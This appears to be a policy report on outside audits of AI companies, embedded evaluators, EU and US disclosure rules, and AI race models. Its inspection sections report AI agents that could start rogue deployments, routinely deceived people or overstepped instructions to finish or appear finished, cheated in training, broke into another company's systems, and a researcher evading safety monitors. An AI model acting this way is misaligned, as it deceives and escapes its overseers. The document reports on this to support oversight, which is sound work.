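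The levels cover auditors' pay and publication rights in less detail. Brundage and colleagues require level 3 auditors to be paid by someone other than the company, and they allow auditors to publish a shortened report while the company's board receives the full one. A ranking should score the right to publish separately from access, because deep access is of little use to the public if the company can veto the report. But companies usually negotiate access through confidential contracts, so a ranker would first have to persuade them to reveal the terms.

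### METR's inspections before the pledges

Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 inspection of Anthropic among the first at level 1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this evidence, so readers would know which ones they could not check themselves.

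In early 2026 METR extended this work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used them. The inspection concerned loss of control, and in particular "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

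- The agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.
- On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished.
- Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

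METR expected rogue deployments that are harder to shut down to become much more plausible within months.

One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI agent to test the software that monitors such agents. The researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for these models to defeat. An outsider could not have learned this from a system card.

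The inspection went beyond level 1 because it covered the companies' internal use of AI as well as their models. But in its summary, METR gives its main conclusions for the four companies together, and reports that monitoring systems varied in quality without identifying whose were worse. Pooling the results may have made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it also prevents customers and investors from using the summary to compare them.

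A company can also limit an inspection by agreeing its scope in advance. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to address it. OpenAI investigated that itself and reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. Without access to the training records, the outside researchers could not check OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose, which matters most for preventing a repeat.

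### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. His promise came after researchers left and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". The timing suggests that scandal and criticism prompted the pledges, much as the Snowden leaks prompted companies to publish transparency reports.

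Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. They used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release, when a company's staff may already have been using it for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a model test does not cover.

Earlier versions of a model can also behave differently from the final one. Apollo, which evaluates AI for deceptive behaviour, compared versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 after giving them extra training for the experiment. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the system grading it, against its developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Someone who tested only the late version would not know that the behaviour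 had become more common during training.

Anthropic acted first. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic will still keep some information from the public, such as details of its training and computing power. The team has six members, and a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If they can choose which records to check, they could still reach level 2 on the topics they have time for.

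Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture, which raises more doubt about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough not to, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with a partner. METR, by contrast, relies on donors and accepts no payment for risk assessments, though it accepts free use of companies' models.

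OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire will also publish its findings.

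The assessors can see OpenAI's unreleased model versions, source code and training data when their task requires it, but in some other ways they have much less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

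This restriction matters more because of a dispute in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Staff who fear for their jobs will tell an inspector less, whichever account is correct.

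In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, since the assessors are limited to narrow topics and approved contacts. They may learn as much about those topics as level 2 auditors would, but they cannot judge the company as a whole.

Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If other evaluators get the same right, anyone ranking AI companies could compare the terms these companies give evaluators without waiting for the companies to publish them.

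By late November 2026 both companies had taken steps to let evaluators in, but the new arrangements had apparently produced no published findings yet. If Apollo started work when it announced its four-month pilot, the pilot will end in March 2027.

### Can a company let inspectors in without losing its secrets?

Companies object that an inspector could leak a training method or a weakness that criminals could exploit. The worry is reasonable, because attackers target inspectors too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

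Outside tests of AI models usually put one side's secrets at risk. If evaluators send their questions to the company, it could use them to prepare its next model. If the company hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it risks losing its most valuable property. Google DeepMind and AVERI tried a technical solution in the summer of 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes their test, in which neither side saw the other's secrets.

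The partners used an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. They first agreed on the software that would run inside it. The hardware then produced a cryptographic proof that it was running that software, and both sides sent in their encrypted material. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers and grade them.

The software also contained trade secrets, so each side could hide parts of its code from the other. The design restricted those hidden parts to approved operations that could not send data out of the enclave. Google's model was too complex to fit this design fully, and AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and checked the cryptographic proof. AVERI therefore had to trust Google to some extent, as the joint technical report acknowledges.

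AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model from 2025, on unused questions from a safety test run by the AI benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. The partners published the method but no safety score. The pilot did not cover Google's internal records or decisions, so it falls short of level 1 as an audit of the company.

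OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that a 2024 trial of the method by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Two years later, Google and the evaluators trusted the method with real secrets, which is better evidence that it works. The method added less than 5% to the computing required, by the technical report's estimate, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

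An enclave cannot protect what an employee says in an interview, and auditors need to read the documents behind a safety decision to judge it. For such material, Brundage and colleagues suggest older methods, such as letting a few auditors read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. They have good reason to impose such controls on inspectors, but the need for secrecy is a weak reason to refuse inspection altogether.

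### What a company gains from an inspection

An AI company that opens its records to inspectors can already hope to win customers' trust, but there seem to be no figures showing that customers have chosen a company for this reason. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help businesses adopt AI with more confidence. They also propose stronger rewards, because they do not think audits will spread quickly enough otherwise.

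Insurance could give AI companies a financial reason to be audited. Insurers have asked authorities to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to buy only from AI companies with explicit insurance for such risks. Insurers could then charge less to companies that had passed an audit. Governments could also make an audit a condition of their own contracts, especially in health and defence. Both ideas were still proposals in January 2026.

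Legal protection would probably be worth more to a company, because an inspector's report can become evidence against it. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The original 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. But a certifier that depends on companies for its income might be too lenient. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill was law in January 2026.

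Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower "safe harbour" that would protect auditors and researchers acting in good faith while still allowing victims to sue. Brundage has also suggested a rule that companies pay for audits but do not choose the auditor.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed it. It probably had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But the accord is voluntary, and CNBC noted in October that nobody had settled how to fund evaluators, how much access they would get or who they would report to.

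Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require companies that develop the most advanced AI and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year from January 2028. Even at the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, a level 1 audit would cost such a company at most 0.12% of its revenue, so the fee itself is a minor burden. The audits will check whether companies comply with the law, but companies will have to publish only a high-level summary, so the public may learn little about what the auditors saw.

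## Legal rewards and duties for disclosing training data and safety practice

The European Union uses both a duty and a reward to get AI companies to disclose more. The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models (its term for foundation models) to keep technical records, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies that sign and follow the voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, can more easily show that they comply with the Act.

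According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code and more than 1,400 participants contributed. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

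### What signatories disclose, and to whom

Signatories to the transparency chapter must record many facts about each model. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may receive each fact. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can get the most precise figures.

| Item | AI Office | National regulators | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
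| Number of parameters in the model | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Kinds of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company obtained and selected its data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Computing power used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
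| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

Regulators receive this information only if the AI Office requests it, and they must keep it confidential. Businesses that build on the model receive the information meant for them without having to request it. If they ask for more, the company normally has 14 days to answer, according to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*.

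This chapter requires signatories to publish only an address for such requests. The Code encourages them to consider publishing the rest. The Open Data Institute, which campaigns for better use of data, criticised this gap and called for public transparency reports.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires its signatories to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models), so a company can follow the whole Code and still tell the public very little.

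### What a company gains by signing

The most certain benefit is a simpler way to show compliance. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures point by point. They may also face more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

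Signing the Code does not give a company the presumption of legal compliance that it would get by following an official European technical standard.

Signatories may also pay smaller fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the Act's rule on fines, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account. The guidelines say only that it "may" treat commitments a company has carried out as a mitigating factor. Neither document specifies how much a fine would be reduced.

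The Commission also promised that, in the first year, the AI Office would assume good faith and help signatories comply if they had not yet carried out every commitment. But the Commission could not fine any company under these rules until 2 August 2026, so the promise gave signatories little extra protection.

A signatory gets the same legal benefits whether it publishes all its documentation or shows it only to those entitled to see it. Because the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, outsiders cannot measure whether the Code has made companies more open with regulators.

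### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the code of practice by 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported. By September 2026, the European Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories. The Commission does not explain the fall, but companies may withdraw at any time.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Cohere, Writer, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
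| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Other well-known companies not on the list | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Nvidia |

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, according to Khayat. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts of the Code would harm innovation. xAI must now show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

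The Commission replies that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, which is legally true because signing is voluntary. But signatories accept commitments more specific than the Act's, such as the 14-day deadline, and so give up some freedom to interpret the law themselves. Meta evidently valued that freedom more than lighter supervision. Signatories scored higher on average in the transparency index, but probably not because of the Code.

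### The compulsory summary of training data

Companies must publish a summary of their training data even if they refuse to sign the Code. This duty also covers companies that release their models free under an open-source licence, although most of them are exempt from the documentation rules. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others use their legal rights.

Companies must fill in a template with three parts. The first covers the company, the model and the amount of each kind of data, in very broad bands. For text, the top band is anything above 10 trillion tokens. In the second, companies list their data sources, including large public datasets, private data, crawled websites, users' chats and AI-generated data. They should name the largest websites they crawled, normally the top 10% by amount of content. The third covers how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and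 removed illegal material.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They may leave out information about an older model if they no longer have it or if retrieving it would be too burdensome, but they must say so and explain why.

At first, most companies ignored the duty. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions with their new models in 2025, much as they had before the law. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had published none.

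Blankvoort and colleagues graded each summary on 242 questions, such as whether the company gave its contact details. Each answer earned full, half or no credit, and important questions counted for more. The researchers combined the results into one grade for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and another for usefulness (whether readers can act on it). One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, whereas the transparency index's scorers worked independently.

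The same researchers' group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, now keeps a running count of summaries, which allows a comparison between the periods before and after enforcement began. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of the six companies that had published none in January. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 without a proper summary, but the model now has one.

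The threat of fines is the most likely reason for the change, since by January the duty had already applied for five months and companies had known the template since July 2025. Part of the rise reflects the release of more models, and press coverage of the missing summaries may also have helped. But it would be odd for so many competitors to start publishing in the same year without a common deadline.

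The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none, all from companies that signed the whole Code. Google has 14 of them. IBM, which scored 95 in the transparency index, has four, and the Lab found no published summaries from IBM at all. The Lab calls this list preliminary, and it may have searched signatories' products more thoroughly than others'. Even so, signing the Code does not ensure that a company publishes what the law requires. The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to press coverage cited by the Lab, but there seem to have been no fines yet.

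### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, an open model from a public research initiative. Both use the Commission's template, but a copyright holder would learn much more from the Swiss summary.

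| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Code | Yes | No |
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets named | One, Common Crawl | 18, with links |
| Private data from other parties | Yes, sources unnamed | None |
| Websites crawled | Broad categories, no names | No details |
| Users' chats | Yes, subject to users' settings | None |
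| AI models used to make training data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Used, but not named |
| Lab's grade for transparency | C+ | B+ |
| Lab's grade for usefulness | D+ | A+ |

A novelist or news site could look through the 18 Apertus datasets for their own work. They could also search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but would not know which pages OpenAI had filtered out before training. They could not tell whether their work was in the private data or on the sites that OpenAI crawled itself. OpenAI describes those sites only by type, such as academic and patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services.

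Some of OpenAI's other answers are hard to interpret. When asked whether it had licensed data from copyright holders, it ticked a box marked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", though the Swiss copy of the template has no such box. It explained that its partnerships "may include" access to private content. It also dated its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the dates must cover material that someone else collected.

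The Swiss summary has gaps too. The institute confirmed that it used crawlers and AI-generated data but left out the follow-up details. OpenAI disclosed more about its crawler and the models that produced its synthetic data. The institute also risked less by naming sources, because it used no private data or chats, chose datasets with permissive licences, and removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including older copies of those pages.

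A company can also get a high grade partly because it has little to report. The image company Bria earned an A for usefulness in January partly because it said that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details. By contrast, Microsoft got a D and an F for its Phi-4 document, in which it answered a question about public data by saying that it obeyed the laws on personal information.

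### Why naming sources can cost more than a fine

The maximum fine under these rules is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

Authors sued Anthropic over copies of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training AI on books was lawful "fair use", but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The case concerned how Anthropic obtained the books, not whether it disclosed them.

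Suppose a company with $20 billion in turnover has used pirated books and must decide whether to name the source. Naming it makes a $1.5 billion settlement more likely, while hiding it risks a fine of up to $600 million. Even if the maximum fine were certain, hiding the source would cost less on average if disclosure raised the chance of the settlement by more than 40 percentage points. If the chance of that fine were one in four, the expected fine would be $150 million and the threshold would fall to 10 points.

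Signing the Code barely changes this calculation. If signing cut the expected fine of $150 million by a fifth, an illustrative figure, it would be worth $30 million. The company would also get this reduction whether or not it named the source, although hiding the source could count against it.

The comparison leaves out some risks of not disclosing. The Commission can order a company to correct a violation or have its model withdrawn from the market, which could cost far more than the fine. Courts can also force a company to reveal its sources during a lawsuit. A company that trained only on material it was entitled to use would take much less risk by naming it. But outsiders cannot infer piracy from a vague summary, because a company with lawful sources may also want to hide them from competitors.

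### California and New York

California and New York require AI companies to publish information but offer no equivalent of the Code's lighter supervision. California's AB 2013 covers training data, and its SB 53 covers catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53.

| | AB 2013 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those offering generative AI to Californians | Those with the most advanced models and over $500 million in annual revenue | As in SB 53 |
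| What they must publish | A general summary of their datasets | A safety framework and a report with each new model | As in SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident to the state | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None stated in the law | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

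Under AB 2013, the summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the company bought or licensed them. California has no official template as detailed as the EU's, so companies can answer in more general terms. xAI sued the state in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

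Companies covered by SB 53 largely decide what to promise in their safety frameworks, but they must keep those promises or risk a penalty. The law therefore makes existing promises more reliable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine is 600 times as large. Companies have nevertheless adapted to SB 53. Anthropic's separate compliance framework and Meta's draft whistleblowing rules both follow the law closely. The large companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying required little extra from them.

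The Dublin researchers' count seems to have no American equivalent, so nobody can say how much either Californian law has increased disclosure. The RAISE Act had not taken effect by early December 2026.

### Does a duty make a reward unnecessary?

The case for relying on a duty alone is that it reaches companies that do not want the reward. Meta refused to sign the Code but has published summaries for three models, and DeepSeek and Midjourney, which also did not sign, have published summaries too. A reward also goes to companies that would have disclosed anyway.

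The usual objection is that companies required to disclose will disclose only the legal minimum. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The Lab's grades support the objection. It gave a D+ for usefulness to all seven Claude summaries that it had graded C for transparency, and to Meta's three summaries. Small and public projects such as Pleias and Apertus earned most of the highest grades.

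However, a weak summary may fall below the legal minimum. If the AI Office enforced the template's existing requirement to name websites, companies would have to disclose more without any new reward. The jump from five summaries to 80 suggests that companies respond to a credible threat of enforcement, at least by publishing a document. Whether they would publish better documents depends on what the AI Office accepts.

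The Code does not show whether rewards would work better, because it rewards companies mainly for cooperating with regulators. To encourage fuller public summaries, the Commission could reserve its largest reductions in fines for companies that name their sources in detail. But even cancelling a $600 million fine would not cover a $1.5 billion settlement. Protecting companies from copyright claims over the sources they disclose would remove the larger cost, but it would hurt the authors whom the summary is supposed to help.

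## Disclosing research progress and milestones

American law requires AI companies to publish very little about how fast their own research is advancing, but in 2026 some began to share this voluntarily. Their main figures measure how much of the work of building new AI models is already done by current ones. If that share grows, progress could speed up with little warning to outsiders.

### What companies report about their research

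Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". According to the company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index counts work at a level Anthropic calls AL4, where people still supervise the work. Anthropic calculates the index itself and notes that it used its own models to rate the work.

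In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached a milestone, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI itself wrote this definition, took the measurements and declared the goal met. Help Net Security reported the same month that people still had to step in during more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure is more informative than the milestone because outsiders can track how it changes. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

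The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes other results from Anthropic in its 2026 report on automated AI research. In one experiment, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%. Two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days improved it by 23%, but two people are a very small comparison group.

Outsiders can check some of these claims by testing public models. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models sped up the trend in AI capabilities, but IFP notes that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. Outsiders cannot test models that a company uses only internally, though, or count the projects that Claude led. To verify the 26%, they would need the list of projects, the rules for rating them and a sample of the underlying records. The METR team that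 now works inside Anthropic could in principle examine such a sample.

It is hard to guess whether a company would want to overstate or understate such a figure. A high share advertises the model to customers and investors, but it may alarm regulators.

### Three proposals for more openness

IFP wants AI companies to publish five categories of information:

- General findings about AI, such as how much a model improves when a company spends more computing power on training it.
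- Tests of the skills that AI research needs, such as coding, designing experiments and managing projects.
- The company's own use of automation, including how often people review the AI's work, how the company divides its computing power, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones.
- Its rules for managing the risks of automated research, and any incidents.
- The documents that set out the values and rules its models should follow.

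IFP wants Congress to require the last two but would keep disclosure of the research metrics in the first three voluntary. The public, outside researchers and governments would gain most from the metrics, while the disadvantages would fall on the companies. IFP considers those disadvantages manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general findings. It would let companies keep some recent breakthroughs secret, but it argues that the public interest in a company's automation figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity.

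The proposal offers no reward to the first company that complies. IFP asks employees to press their managers and suggests that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum revive older habits of openness. It points out that OpenAI published a detailed description of GPT-3's design and training data in 2020. OpenAI had stopped doing this by GPT-4, once its models had become valuable. Without a reward, companies will probably publish the metrics that make them look good.

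The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, proposes "total research transparency" as part of an agreement between the United States and China to control the pace of AI. Under the proposal, the public could immediately see almost all the code, experiments and training runs of the leading companies. Only the models' weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments there. The centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, so smuggling out the weights of a large model would be very slow.

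Disclosure would let regulators consult experts who do not work for the companies they regulate. It would also help outside safety researchers. When METR inspected four companies in 2026, it had to show in advance how each fact it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, which left little room to discover unexpected problems. Companies would also have less reason to race for a new method, because their rivals would get it at once.

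If they disclosed their research, the leading companies would lose the secrets that keep them ahead, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. Secret projects elsewhere could also copy the published methods. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of advances in algorithms would leak under its plan, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside secure data centres. It accepts the extra leaks because it fears badly informed regulation more than secret projects. A company that opened its research alone would give away its methods and receive none in return, so the plan depends on governments binding all companies at once.

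A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, would require any company whose researchers use a new model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. DeepMind could use Anthropic's model to turn that data into a better scientific model than Anthropic could build. Anthropic would then gain less from automating research and might spend less on it.

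Companies that are behind would gain most, and the leader would lose out. Companies clearly value having such tools to themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using its coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5. A company could charge rivals for access, but it might then set an absurdly high price or supply a weaker version, so regulators would have to prevent both. The first company to comply voluntarily would earn some fees but strengthen its competitors. Even the proposal's supporters concede that it would probably speed up AI progress at first, by making trailing companies competitive again.

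### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

How much transparency is best during an AI race was one of the questions that GoodAI's workshops in 2017 left open. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already given a discouraging answer. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. The model has five variables:

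- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- *Δ* is the gap in capability between the best team and the next.

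Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. The winner's level of safety, which can be at most 1, then depends on what the teams know.

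| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *μ* / (*en*) |
| Only its own capability | *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Every team's capability | *Δ* / *e* |

The last formula follows from what the second-best team could gain by overtaking the leader. To win, it would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*, and would succeed with probability *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* is *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can take that much care without tempting its rival to overtake, and a smaller lead allows less care.

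For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.0, with enmity of 1 and *μ* of 3. If each team knows only its own capability, the better team sets its safety at 1.5/2, or 0.75, and wins with a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the better team sees that its lead is only 0.5 and cuts its safety to 0.5, which doubles the risk to 50%. Publicity would have helped if the weaker team's capability had been 0.2, because the better team would have known that it was safely ahead and taken every precaution.

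The effect of close races outweighs that of races with a comfortable lead when averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities. The next table gives the average risk of disaster for this example and three variations, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
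| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

In the first row, publishing capabilities doubles the risk from 15% to 30%. The risk is zero when teams do not know even their own capability. In that case, if a team cut its safety from 1 to 0.97, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point, but the added risk of causing a disaster, about 1.5 points, would outweigh the gain.

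Measuring progress can therefore be harmful in this model even if the company keeps the result to itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were almost completely ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Internal measures such as Anthropic's index probably reduce that ignorance.

Publicity is less harmful in the other rows. With five teams, it adds only four percentage points to an already high risk. It lowers the risk when enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent rivals from building trust. If openness reduced enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk with public capabilities would be 16%, almost the same as the 15% for hostile teams with secret capabilities.

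The effect of openness also depends on what a company discloses. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) summarises a 2017 analysis by Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model. Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Openness about safety techniques is plausibly good in the short and long term. Openness about code, science and capabilities could intensify the race, but it could also make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI and easier for others to prepare countermeasures.

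In the race model, publishing a progress figure reveals the gap between two companies, but sharing code also shrinks it. If capabilities are public, a smaller gap leads the winner to take fewer precautions.

### When seeing a rival helps

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that information about each other usually helps two rival companies stop advancing their technology. In the model, both companies advance at the same speed, and a company that stops cannot restart. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each further advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If both stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they already have.

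If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit even for a company whose rival has already stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

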